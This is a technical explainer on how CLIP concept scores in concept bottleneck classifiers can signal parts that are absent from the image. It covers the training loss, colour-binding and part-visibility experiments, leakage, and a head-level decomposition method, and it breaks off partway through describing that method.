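# Spurious correlations in CLIP embedding spaces: classifiers that rely on concepts absent from the image

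## How CLIP scores a concept and how a classifier uses the scores

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a word, phrase or sentence into an embedding of the same length. Both kinds of embedding lie in one vector space, so a program can measure how close any picture is to any phrase. Many image classifiers designed to be interpretable use this measurement. They compare a photograph with phrases such as "long tail" or "striped wings", treat a high similarity as a sign that the photograph shows the thing named, and present those phrases as reasons for the predicted class. But the similarity can also be high when the thing named is out of frame, because the phrase is associated with the kind of object in the photograph or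 with the places where such objects are found. Such an association is a spurious correlation. It holds in the training data, and a model can use it without detecting the thing named.

### What the training rewards

Radford and colleagues described CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). The training data are images with captions. At each step the training program takes a batch of *N* image-caption pairs, encodes everything in it and scales every embedding to length 1. The similarity of an image *I* and a text *T* is then

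$$S(I,T)=\langle M_{\text{img}}(I),\,M_{\text{text}}(T)\rangle$$

where $M_{\text{img}}$ and $M_{\text{text}}$ are the two encoders and the angle brackets stand for the dot product (multiply matching entries, then add). For vectors of length 1 this equals the cosine of the angle between them, hence the name cosine similarity. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

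A batch allows *N*² pairings of an image with a caption, and only *N* of them are real. For each image, the similarities to all *N* captions become probabilities:

$$p(T_i\mid I_i)=\frac{\exp(S(I_i,T_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(S(I_i,T_j)/\tau)}$$

The number τ controls how strongly a difference in similarity affects *p*. Training lowers the average of −log *p* for the real pairs, with *p* computed across captions for each image and again across images for each caption. The CLIP paper describes the task as predicting which text "as a whole" goes with which image.

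Suppose a close-up of a cat's face has the caption "our cat Milo". The loss falls when this caption scores higher than the captions of the cars, beaches and birds in the same batch. It doesn't depend on whether everything a caption names is visible. The word "tail" appears in captions of cats and dogs but seldom in captions of cars, so an encoder can match most captions about tails to the right sort of picture by placing every cat picture, including face close-ups, fairly near "tail". Training discourages this shortcut only when a batch contains both the close-up and a caption such as "a cat's tail". Even then, "tail" can score high on the close-up as long as the true caption scores higher, because only the relative scores matter.

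Captions are also short and leave out most of what a picture contains, so the fact that a caption doesn't mention an object is weak evidence that the object is absent. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that attributes CLIP's false detections to this imbalance of information between image and text.

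This effect is visible in *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026), which plots CLIP's similarities for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" on a dataset of cats, dogs and cars. The three scores rose and fell together, and "tail" scored high for cats even in pictures of only the face. Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024), in *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, suggest that backgrounds may affect concept scores in a similar way. If the training pictures mostly show waterbirds in front of the sea, the embedding of a waterbird's features may partly encode the sea as well. They offer this as a possible cause, which would need to be checked against CLIP's training data.

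### From a list of concepts to a class

The classifiers discussed here are concept bottleneck models (CBMs). *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave them their name and general form. A class is the label the model has to predict, such as a bird species. A concept is a word or phrase meant to name something visible that helps to decide the class. The prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* maps an image *x* to a vector of concept scores and *f* maps those scores to a class. The scores form a bottleneck because *f* receives no other information about the image. A user can see which scores determined a prediction, and can also intervene by overwriting a score and watching the prediction change.

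In the original version, people supply the concept labels. Koh and colleagues used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and a set of knee x-rays labelled with ten clinical signs. They trained *g* and *f* in three ways. Independent training fits *f* on the true concept labels, sequential training fits *f* on the outputs of an already trained *g*, and joint training fits both at once, with a number λ that sets the weight of concept errors relative to class errors. On birds, where *f* was a single linear layer, the class error was 24.0 per cent with independent training, 24.3 with sequential and 19.9 with joint, compared with 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network. The average concept error was about 3 per cent.

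That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems that the model detects concepts in the image. The bird labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote per species: if annotators marked more than half of the crows as having black wings, every crow received that label. A photograph that hides the wings still has the label, so a model can be marked correct for inferring wing color from the species. The x-ray labels do describe individual images. The problem predates the use of CLIP. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) applied post-hoc interpretability methods to CBMs trained on human labels and concluded that the concepts did not correspond to anything semantically meaningful in the input.

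Builders of CBMs turned to CLIP because labelling every image with every concept is expensive. To build a CLIP-based CBM, they start with a concept set, the list of phrases the classifier may use. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, took theirs from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, such as that a cat has whiskers, four legs and sharp claws. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, prompted the language model GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising a class, for its superclasses, and for "the things most commonly seen around" it. The last of these prompts adds concepts that often appear alongside the class but aren't part of it.

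Next, the text encoder embeds each phrase once, the image encoder embeds the photograph, and the similarities $S(I,k_1),\dots,S(I,k_M)$ make up the score vector. Different phrases have different typical similarities, so the builder usually rescales them. In *CHOQOLATE* the rescaling maps the lowest similarity that a phrase reached in the training set to 0 and the highest to 1:

$$z_j=\frac{S(I,k_j)-\min_j}{\max_j-\min_j}$$

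A normalised score of 0.8 therefore describes how well the image matches the phrase relative to the training images. It does not mean there is an 80 per cent probability that the concept is in the image.

A linear layer then adds up the evidence for each class *r*,

$$\ell_r=b_r+\sum_{j=1}^{M}w_{rj}\,z_j$$

and a softmax, which exponentiates the totals and divides by their sum, turns them into class probabilities. The encoders stay frozen while the weights *w* are fitted to the class labels. A penalty usually pushes most weights to zero so that people can read the rest; Oikarinen and colleagues kept 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. Yang and colleagues, in *Language in a Bottle* (2022), started the weights from GPT-3's own pairing of concepts with classes. At no point does anyone compare a concept score with a record of whether the concept is in the picture.

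CLIP's similarities can also serve as training targets for a layer on top of another image network, an approach that Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, distinguish from using the similarities directly. Oikarinen and colleagues computed CLIP's score for every training image and every concept, then trained one neuron per concept to follow CLIP's pattern of scores across the images. Their model reached about 72 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes, against 76 per cent for the ordinary network. A "tail" neuron trained this way also learns CLIP's mistakes about tails, and Sammani and colleagues warn that CLIP's biases can pass into the image network.

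A classifier can be more accurate with concepts from CLIP's text embeddings than with concepts learned from human-labelled examples. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, Yuksekgonul and colleagues got 83.3 per cent accuracy with the CLIP concepts and 77.7 per cent with the labelled ones. The original model got 88.8 per cent. The two concept lists differed, so this is not a clean comparison of labels with CLIP scores. Accuracy also measures only how well the scores predict the class, and a score can predict the class very well while being wrong about the concept.

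CBMs can also be divided into hard and soft, a distinction separate from whether they use human labels or CLIP. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) defines a hard CBM as one whose class predictor receives only a yes or a no for each concept. A soft CBM passes on real-valued scores. Kim and colleagues classify models built on human annotation as hard and CLIP-based models as soft. CLIP-based models are usually soft, but models built on human annotation can be soft too. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that Koh and colleagues passed real-valued outputs to the class predictor. Their labels for the bird attributes were yes or no, but with sequential and joint training the class predictor received a real-valued score for each attribute.

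### A cat's face, with invented numbers

In this example, a classifier uses three concepts to choose between two classes, "cat" and "car". The photograph is a close-up of a cat's face with the tail out of frame. All the numbers are invented.

| Concept | In the photograph? | Similarity | Range in training | Normalised score | Weight for "cat" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| whiskers | yes | 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.26 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
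| tail | no | 0.23 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| wheels | no | 0.15 | 0.14 to 0.24 | 0.1 | −3.0 | −0.3 |

With no constant term, the total for "cat" is 2.7. The positive contributions add up to 3.0, and the tail supplies 1.2 of that, or 40 per cent. If the weights for "car" are −1.0 for whiskers, −0.5 for tail and 3.0 for wheels, its total is −1.0, and the softmax gives "cat" a probability of 98 per cent.

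The prediction is right, but the explanation, "cat, because of the whiskers and the tail", is wrong about the tail. If a user corrects this by setting the tail score to 0, the totals become 1.5 and −0.6, and the classifier still predicts "cat" with 89 per cent probability. Checking the predicted class would therefore not have revealed the error. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) makes the general point that predictions can be accurate even when concept scores do not represent their assigned meanings.

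The tail score did add 1.2 points, and the table reports the classifier's arithmetic exactly. In this sense, Oikarinen and colleagues are right that their explanations are not approximations, unlike those of many methods that explain a trained network from outside. The mistake is to infer from a high tail score that there is a tail in the picture.

### Three faults that are easy to confuse

The tail score in the example is a concept hallucination, which is a score that indicates a concept is present when it is not visible in the image. Kazmierczak and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, describe it as inferring a concept from context rather than from its actual presence. Because a soft score has no built-in threshold for presence, they compare scores for images that contain a part with scores for images of the same class that lack it, using birds, buildings and everyday objects. A faithful concept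 score rises and falls with the concept's actual presence, so a score that stays low when the tail is in full view is also unfaithful.

A spurious concept predicts a class in the training data without being part of what defines the class. Its score can still correctly reflect whether the concept is in the image. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained on scenes in which wine glasses often appear with dining tables. A model that recognises wine glasses partly by "dining table" will do worse on a glass standing on a windowsill, even if it scores every table correctly. Koh and colleagues, however, argue that concepts need not cause the label. In their example, swelling does not cause arthritis, but if it accompanies severe arthritis, a model can use it, and correcting the swelling score can improve the prediction. This is reasonable as long as the association holds in the images the model will be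 used on.

The remedies also differ. If a sofa helps to predict "cat" and the sofa score is faithful, removing "sofa" from the concept list discards no feature of cats. Removing "tail" would discard a feature that cats do have and that is often visible.

Leakage is information about the class or background that concept scores carry beyond what the concepts' names mean. It can occur even when every score is low. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the classifier also has to tell cats from dogs, and that "wheels" averages 0.10 on cats and 0.14 on dogs. Neither animal has wheels, but a weight of −50 for "cat" turns that gap of 0.04 into a two-point advantage for cat images. Havasi and colleagues give a similar case in which a model rates "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and the reverse for dogs, so that comparing the two scores reveals the species. In their case, training the concept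 predictor together with the class predictor encourages this leakage. A frozen CLIP encoder isn't trained with the classifier, so the extra information in its scores comes from pre-training.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the definition in terms of mutual information, written *I*(*A*;*B*), which measures how much knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. Let $C_i$ be the true presence of concept *i*, $\hat C_i$ its representation in the model and *Y* the class. Task leakage occurs when

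$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

and inter-concept leakage when $\hat C_i$ carries more information about another concept $C_j$ than $C_i$ does. Among cats and dogs the true answer for "wheels" is always no, so $I(C_i;Y)$ is zero and anything the score reveals about the species has leaked. Ragkousis and Parbhoo, in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), measure instead $I(y;\hat c\mid c)$, what the soft scores add about the class once all the hard concepts are known. The two can disagree. If every cat picture shows whiskers or a tail and no car picture does, the true concepts already settle "cat" against "car" and the second measure is zero, even though the tail score gives away cats whose tails are hidden.

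Researchers disagree about how harmful leakage is. Havasi and colleagues object that a supervisor can never be sure whether a score is high because the concept is likely to be present or because the score encodes something else. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If a list omits "scales", for example, a model that lets through no extra information would struggle to recognise reptiles. On this view, some leakage is benign, provided that the model stays accurate and still responds properly when a user corrects its concepts. But Espinosa Zarlenga also requires the concept scores themselves to be accurate, so a score of 0.8 for a cat's tail that isn't in the image is still a failure, whatever else the score encodes.

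A hard bottleneck would not fix the example either, because thresholding the scores at 0.5 turns the tail's 0.8 into a yes. Thresholding does remove the small differences in "wheels" and the leakage they carried, although Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that hard concepts can leak too.

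## Colour-naming tests: how CLIP associates attributes with objects

Concept lists contain many phrases that pair an attribute with an object, such as "striped wings". A faithful score for this phrase would depend on the stripes being on the wings, not on something else in the photograph. Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, tested CLIP on a simple version of this problem. They compared its embedding of a picture of a lemon beside an eggplant with sentences that gave each object different colours. CLIP scored "purple" highest for the lemon and "yellow" highest for the eggplant.

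### The lemon and the eggplant

The pictures came from the Natural-Color Dataset, which shows fruit and vegetables on a white background. Yamada and colleagues used 13 kinds, including bananas, carrots and tomatoes, and placed two different kinds side by side to make 494 test images. They filled the blank in "In this picture, the color of the lemon is ___" with red, yellow, purple, green and orange in turn, and took the sentence most similar to the image as CLIP's answer. Guessing would give 20 per cent accuracy. For pictures of a single item, they replaced the item's name in the prompt with "the object".

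With one item in the picture, CLIP was right 92.9 per cent of the time. With two, it was right 1.1 per cent of the time and gave the other item's colour 93.2 per cent of the time. A model that saw both colours but couldn't tell which belonged to which item would be right about half the time, so an accuracy of 1 per cent means that something pulls the score towards the wrong colour. Yamada and colleagues call this concept association bias (CAB) and measure it as

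$$\text{CAB}=\frac{A_{\text{other}}-A_{\text{named}}+1}{2}$$

where $A_{\text{named}}$ is the share of answers that give the named item's colour and $A_{\text{other}}$ the share that give the other item's. A value of 0.5 means no lean either way, and 1 means that the answer is always the other item's colour. CLIP scored 0.961. Across nine versions of its image encoder the value ranged from 0.860 to 0.961, with no clear benefit from size.

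As a control, they used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make fruit and vegetables in the wrong colours, such as a red lemon. With these images, the bias almost disappeared. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) repeated both tests on OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a larger open-source version of CLIP, with prompts such as "a red strawberry and another object".

| Test | One item: right colour | Two items: named item's colour | Two items: other item's colour |
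|---|---|---|---|
| Yamada and colleagues, natural colours | 92.9% | 1.1% | 93.2% |
| Yamada and colleagues, unnatural colours | about 80% | 43.6% | 51.7% |
| Fathi and colleagues, natural colours | 95.8% | 11.2% | 86.7% |
| Fathi and colleagues, unnatural colours | 100% | 61.9% | 36.1% |

Both experiments found a strong bias towards the wrong item's colour when the objects had their natural colours, and little or none when they didn't. In the second case, Yamada and colleagues' model chose almost evenly between the two visible colours, while OpenCLIP gave the right colour more often than the wrong one. The experiments used different models, prompts and pictures, so it isn't clear which of these caused the difference.

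### How "purple" comes to fit a lemon

Yamada and colleagues suggest that CLIP treats both the image and the sentence as a "bag of concepts", an unordered collection with no record of which colour goes with which object. The image's bag contains lemon, yellow, eggplant and purple. "Yellow lemon" and "purple lemon" each name two of these concepts, so they would match the image equally well if the word "lemon" didn't already imply yellow. Because it does, adding "yellow" accounts for nothing new in the picture, while adding "purple" partly accounts for the eggplant.

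A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this works with cosine similarity. Let the image be the sum of a lemon direction and an eggplant direction, at right angles and of length 1. Let the word "lemon" be one unit along the lemon direction, "yellow" half a unit along the same direction, and "purple" half a unit along the eggplant direction. Then

$$\cos(\text{image},\text{yellow lemon})=\frac{1.5}{1.5\sqrt{2}}\approx 0.71$$

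$$\cos(\text{image},\text{purple lemon})=\frac{1+0.5}{\sqrt{1.25}\,\sqrt{2}}\approx 0.95$$

CLIP chooses "purple lemon" because the phrase partly matches both objects. If the lemon is red and the eggplant green, the word "lemon" doesn't imply red, so both colours still need to be matched and neither has a clear advantage.

Several variations fit this account. The bias persisted when Yamada and colleagues scrambled the prompt into "The color of [color] is [object]", and even when they wrote that the object's colour was *not* the one given. When they added the fruit and vegetable names to the possible answers, CLIP tended to pick a name over a colour, so "purple" seems to be a substitute for "eggplant". They also tried words with weaker links to the object, as ranked by ConceptNet, and the bias shrank as the links weakened, although the trend was noisy.

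### Misplaced colours and absent colours

Purple is visible in the lemon picture, so a concept score for "purple" alone would be correct, and only "purple lemon" would be wrong. The experiment is therefore evidence that CLIP attaches attributes to the wrong object, not that it detects something absent from the image. This matters for any concept that combines an attribute with an object, such as "striped wings".

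The proposed mechanism could produce that error too. If "purple" partly stands for "eggplant", "tail" may partly stand for "cat", and would then score high on a picture of only the face. But natural eggplants are purple, so the test with natural colours can't show whether CLIP is responding to the colour or the object. Unnatural colours make the two distinguishable, and in that test CLIP usually named a visible colour rather than one merely associated with the object. The two visible colours made up 43.6 and 51.7 per cent of its answers, and all other answers about 5 per cent.

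After Yamada and colleagues tried to repair the model, it often named colours absent from the image. They kept CLIP frozen and added a layer that processes the image and text embeddings together, which they trained on VQA-v2, a set of questions about photographs. Accuracy on natural pairs rose from 1.1 to 35.2 per cent. On unnatural pairs it fell from 43.6 to 21.6 per cent, and only 7.7 per cent of answers gave the other item's colour, so about 70 per cent matched neither item. Yamada and colleagues conclude that the extra training mostly taught the model which colours objects usually have. Such a model would tend to call a red lemon yellow, yet it would score higher on a test that used ordinary photographs.

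CLIP shows the same bias with parts as with colours. Yamada and colleagues had CLIP complete sentences such as "In this picture, the human has ___" for 356 computer-generated scenes, using eight object-part pairs, including cat and tail, and car and wheel. CLIP tended to choose the part that belonged to the unnamed object. In Fathi and colleagues' version, OpenCLIP chose the named object's part 9.5 per cent of the time and the other object's part 60.2 per cent of the time. Even with a single object, it chose the correct part only 35.6 per cent of the time, so these figures reflect both the bias and difficulty in recognising parts.

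### Captions that mention absent objects

*Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) tests absence more directly. Its benchmark, OHD-Caps, has 1,500 test images from three captioning datasets. Each image has one correct caption and 27 wrong ones, which the language model GPT-4 made by editing the correct one. In 21 of the wrong captions, GPT-4 inserted one to three objects that are not in the image. Some were random, some were common across the dataset, and some often appear with the objects in the picture. The other six captions leave out or alter something. A model gets an image right only if it scores the correct caption above all 27 others, which would happen by chance 3.6 per cent of the time.

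The original CLIP models passed on 14.1 to 19.0 per cent of images. Later models in the same family did better. The best, a version of SigLIP, which replaces CLIP's softmax loss with a sigmoid loss, reached 39.6 per cent. BLIP-2, which can process image and text together before scoring them, reached 48.7 per cent. These scores are low, but the test is strict, because a model fails an image if it ranks even one wrong caption first. The overall score doesn't show whether associated objects cause more errors than random ones, as the association account would predict.

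Some of the failure may come from scoring a whole caption at once. *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?* (2025) introduces a finer-grained score that parses the caption but leaves CLIP unchanged. It reports accuracy gains of up to 39.6 per cent on OHD-Caps and concludes that the image encoder may not be the main cause. The finer score still did 21.8 to 38.6 per cent worse than models with further training. A concept bottleneck already scores short phrases one at a time, so an absent object can't be hidden in a mostly correct caption, but testing whether the phrases are reliable requires images of the same class with and without the named part.

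### Tracing false matches to components of the embedding

The colour and caption tests start from errors that the researchers built in. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, instead searched ordinary photographs for false matches and asked which components of the image embedding produced them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few active directions from a large learned set. Theirs had 30,000 directions, or components, with at most 64 active per image. If *y* is the similarity of an image and a text, and $a_j$ is the activation of component *j*, the component's relevance is

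$$R_j\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

This estimates how much the similarity would fall if the component's activation were zero. When Dreyer and colleagues switched off components in order of relevance, the similarity fell much faster than when they switched them off at random.

To find outliers, they computed each component's relevance to a class name on about 200 images of that class from ImageNet, and recorded the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. They then looked at images of *other* classes that scored nearly as high as the real members. They flagged a component if

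$$z=\frac{R_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}>3$$

and if it was active at least ten times. A flagged component contributes far more to the false match than it normally does to a true one. They inspected the flagged components by hand and sorted 232 failure cases into four kinds.

The AUC measures how well CLIP separates true images from these false matches. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true image scores above a randomly chosen false match. The last column of the table gives the average change in AUC when ImageNet's longer description replaces the short class name.

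| Kind of failure | Cases | Change in AUC with a longer description |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words, such as "crane" (bird or machine) | 76 | +0.135 |
| Compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 | +0.060 |
| Written text in the image | 21 | +0.068 |
| Visual correlations | 57 | −0.001 |

Better wording helps with the two thirds of cases that concern the meaning of words. The gain for written text is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.038. For visual correlations, better wording made no difference. Anyone writing a concept list can therefore replace "crane" with a more specific term, but rephrasing is unlikely to help where the image itself contains a misleading cue.

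Larger models were better at separating true images from false matches, but they still showed all four kinds of failure. The largest model also had different training data, so size may not explain all of its advantage. Dreyer and colleagues found the 232 cases with one mid-sized model, using fixed thresholds and their own judgement, so the count is not an error rate for CLIP.

Linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings coped better with ambiguous words and written text than CLIP's text matching did. But they were more vulnerable to visual correlations, because fitting weights to class labels can make a classifier depend on them more. In a skin-cancer test, a linear classifier had learned to treat a red tint as a sign that a lesion was not melanoma. Adding red to the images cut its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5 to 59.9 per cent.

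### Co-occurrence, weak binding and short captions

Researchers have offered three explanations for these associations, which compete only in part.

One explanation is that the associated things occur together in the training data. This explains why "purple" in particular can stand for an eggplant. The bias also disappears when the colours are unnatural, which is good evidence for this explanation. The evidence is indirect, however, because Yamada and colleagues took association strengths from ConceptNet rather than from counts of CLIP's training captions, and Fathi and colleagues inferred co-occurrence from the contrast between natural and unnatural colours.

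Co-occurrence doesn't explain why CLIP fails to notice that the purple is on the wrong object. For that, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, blame the geometry of the embeddings. They argue that if an embedding space represents objects well, an image of two objects *x* and *y* must lie along the sum of their separate embeddings. Giving an object an attribute *a* adds a small shift towards the text embedding of *a*. For a red car and a black ball, with *a* for red and *b* for black, this gives

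$$\mathbf{i}(x_a,y_b)\propto(1-\delta)\big(\mathbf{i}(x)+\mathbf{i}(y)\big)+p\,\mathbf{t}(a)+q\,\mathbf{t}(b)$$

where δ is small and *p* and *q* set the size of each shift. Swapping the colours leaves the sum unchanged, so a black car with a red ball gets the same embedding. The derivation assumes that each colour is equally typical of both objects. It therefore fits the near-even choice between unnatural colours better than the strong pull towards "purple", which needs an unequal association.

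Real CLIP embeddings retain some information about which attribute belongs to which object. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained linear classifiers on frozen embeddings of scenes such as a blue cylinder and a red cube. The classifiers could recover these pairings from the image embedding and from the text embedding separately, so scenes with swapped attributes must have different embeddings. CLIP's failure to match attributes to objects must therefore lie largely in the comparison between image and text, which produces the concept score.

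Other results suggest that CLIP's binding of colours to objects is weak rather than missing. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) tested whether CLIP could name the colour of an object or its background. CLIP usually matched the colours correctly when both parts were coloured, or when both were black, white or grey. When only one part was coloured, CLIP tended to give that colour for the other part too. Kang and colleagues kept CLIP frozen but trained a small network on the similarities between every word and every patch of the image. On a two-choice fruit-colour test, where chance is 50 per cent, their network scored up to 95.7 per cent, compared with 63.1 for the underlying CLIP model and 53.6 for SigLIP.

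The remaining explanation is that training is too easy, because captions are short and the wrong ones in a batch are usually simple to rule out. Liu and colleagues favour this explanation. They fine-tuned CLIP with wrong captions that differed from the right one by only a few objects, and its pass rate on OHD-Caps rose from 14.3 to 82.5 per cent, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 63.3 to 60.5 per cent. The gain supports their explanation, but GPT-4 edited the wrong captions for both training and testing, so the model may have learned partly to recognise GPT-4's edits. A test with wrong captions written by people would help to show how much of the gain came from this.

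## Part-visibility tests on birds, buildings and ImageNet objects

A faithful score for "long tail" would be higher for a photograph of a whole orchard oriole than for one that cuts off its tail. Kazmierczak and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for parts of birds, buildings and everyday objects, and found that CLIP's score for a part hardly depends on whether the part is visible. Many classifiers rely on such scores. Of the 29 concept-based models the paper lists as examples, 28 use CLIP.

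### Three groups of photographs

Each comparison uses a class $c_1$, a concept $k$ that belongs to it, and another class $c_2$ that lacks it. For "long tail", $c_1$ is the orchard oriole and $c_2$ is the least auklet, a seabird with a short tail. The researchers drew three groups of images at random: orioles with the tail visible, orioles with the tail out of view, and auklets. They averaged the CLIP similarity between the images in each group and the phrase, and repeated the draw ten times.

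Ten of these triplets came from CUB, the set of bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. Ten came from ImageNet, where the parts included a cat's tail, a fly's wing and the wheel of a Model T car. Nine came from MonumAI, a collection of 908 photographs of monuments in four architectural styles, with concepts such as "pointed arch" for Gothic buildings. The table gives the average similarities, on a scale where 18 means a cosine of about 0.18. The failure rate is the share of cases in which the $c_1$ group without the part scored higher than the $c_1$ group with it.

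| Dataset | $c_1$, part visible | $c_1$, part not visible | $c_2$, no such part | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 ± 2.45 | 18.09 ± 2.38 | 16.71 ± 2.75 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 15.58 ± 1.74 | 15.61 ± 1.65 | 12.73 ± 2.06 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 ± 1.93 | 19.18 ± 1.37 | 14.82 ± 1.80 | 0.40 |

On CUB, birds scored 0.03 points higher when the part was out of view. A visible part raised the average by 0.07 points on MonumAI and 0.17 on ImageNet. Changing the class had a much larger effect. Images of $c_1$ that didn't show the part still scored 1.38 points above images of $c_2$ on MonumAI, 2.88 on CUB and 4.36 on ImageNet. A high score for "long tail" therefore helps distinguish an oriole from an auklet, but barely indicates whether the bird's tail is in the picture.

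A failure rate of 0.50 is chance, because if the score carried no information about visibility, either group would be equally likely to score higher. A perfect detector would have a failure rate of 0. The rates of 0.40 are slightly better than chance but are based on very few phrases. If the ten draws for each triplet mostly agree, 0.40 on ImageNet amounts to about four failures in ten phrases, and ten coin tosses would produce four or fewer heads 38 per cent of the time.

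The spread of the scores supports the same conclusion. If the ± figures are standard deviations across images, a visible part shifts the score by at most 0.1 standard deviations, while a change of class shifts it by 0.5 to more than 2.5. But the averages pool phrases that each have their own typical similarity, so some of the spread comes from the phrases rather than the images. Pooling can also hide opposite effects. If CLIP responded correctly to tails and wrongly to wheels, the two would cancel out. The averages therefore can't show whether some parts are easier for CLIP than others.

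### Close-ups, comparison classes and labels

Kazmierczak and colleagues note that pictures without the part are more often close-ups, and they think close-ups raise the score. This difference between the groups could hide a real response to the part. For example, if a visible tail and a close view each added 0.5 points, the two groups could have the same average even though CLIP had responded to the tail.

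This would not make the score reliable as CBMs use it, because the class predictor receives only the total, which doesn't distinguish a visible tail from a close view. But the image embedding could still contain information about the tail that another method could recover. Photographs matched for distance and pose would resolve this, but the groups in this experiment were not matched.

The size of the class effect depends on the choice of $c_2$. For ImageNet, the researchers compared tiger cats with gondolas for "tail", flies with strawberries for "wing", and analogue clocks with goldfish for "dial". Any measure that distinguishes such different objects would give a large difference. In MonumAI, both classes are buildings, and the difference is much smaller. The "brown or grayish body" test pairs whip-poor-wills with rock wrens, which are also greyish brown, so at least one comparison class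 may have the concept it is supposed to lack. These choices affect only the last group of images, whereas the evidence for hallucination comes from comparing images within $c_1$.

Errors in the labels are a more serious concern because they do affect that comparison. CUB has no outlines for these phrases, so Kazmierczak and colleagues used GroundingDINO, a detector that draws a box around whatever a phrase describes. The detector can miss parts that are visible. For example, a photograph of a whip-poor-will nearly always shows the bird's body, so if the detector draws no box for "brown or grayish body", it probably missed the body.

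Such mistakes pull the two averages together. Let *a* be the share of images in the "visible" group that don't really show the part, and *b* the share in the "not visible" group that do. If the mistakes are unrelated to the score, then

$$\text{measured difference}=(1-a-b)\times\text{true difference}$$

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3, the measured difference would be half the true one. Mistakes of this kind could shrink a moderate effect but would have to be extremely common to erase a large one. MonumAI and ImageNet also gave small differences, and their labels did not come from GroundingDINO. The ImageNet parts came from PartImageNet++, which provides an outline of each part. Some of the ImageNet concepts are still odd choices, such as "key" for computer keyboards, since almost every photograph of a keyboard probably shows at least one key. "Ink cartridge" for fountain pens is a better test,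 since the cartridge is usually hidden inside the pen.

### Splitting the score by attention head

Kazmierczak and colleagues also proposed a remedy called CHILI (Concept Hallucination Inhibition via Localized Interpretability). It leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, splits the similarity score into many small contributions, and keeps those that seem to come from the object.

The method applies to versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts the image into a grid of patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads. Each head adds a weighted mixture of the patch vectors to a running total stored in an extra vector called the class token. After the last layer, a linear map turns the class token into the image embedding.

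Because every layer adds to the total, the embedding is a sum of contributions, and so is its similarity to any text:

$$S(I,T)=\varepsilon+\sum_{l,h,i}A_{i,l,h}(T)$$

The sum runs over every layer *l*, head *h* and patch *i*, where *i* = 0 is the class token. Each term $A_{i,l,h}(T)$ is the dot product of the text embedding with that head's contribution from that patch. The remainder ε contains the class token's starting value and the contributions of the feed-forward blocks between the attention layers.

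Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, applied this decomposition to CLIP. To test how much the remainder matters, they replaced the direct contributions of all feed-forward blocks with their averages over ImageNet. The classification accuracy of three CLIP models fell by only 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points. Among the attention layers, only the last four had a large direct effect. Some heads in those layers seemed to specialise. The phrases that best matched one head's output described shapes, while those for other heads described colours, numbers of objects or places. This makes it plausible that some heads respond to the object and others to its surroundings.

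For a given text, the patches' contributions through one attention head form a heat map, $A_{l,h}$. CHILI first removes isolated spikes from this map by replacing each value with the median of the 3 × 3 square around it. For example, a 9 surrounded by eight values of 1 or 2 becomes a 1 or a 2. CHILI removes these spikes because vision transformers tend to store information about the whole picture in a few patches, whose vectors become unusually large, so a spike's position has little to do with what is visible there. The filter would also erase a real part that fills a single patch, such as the beak of a distant bird.

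Next, CHILI gives each head a weight, using images with outlines of their parts. On each image it selects the patches where the head's filtered map, $f_m(A_{l,h})$, is above its own average. It compares these patches with the outline *G* of a part in that image by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together. The weight is

$$w_{l,h}=\mathbb{E}\left[1-e^{-\alpha\,\text{IoU}}\right]$$

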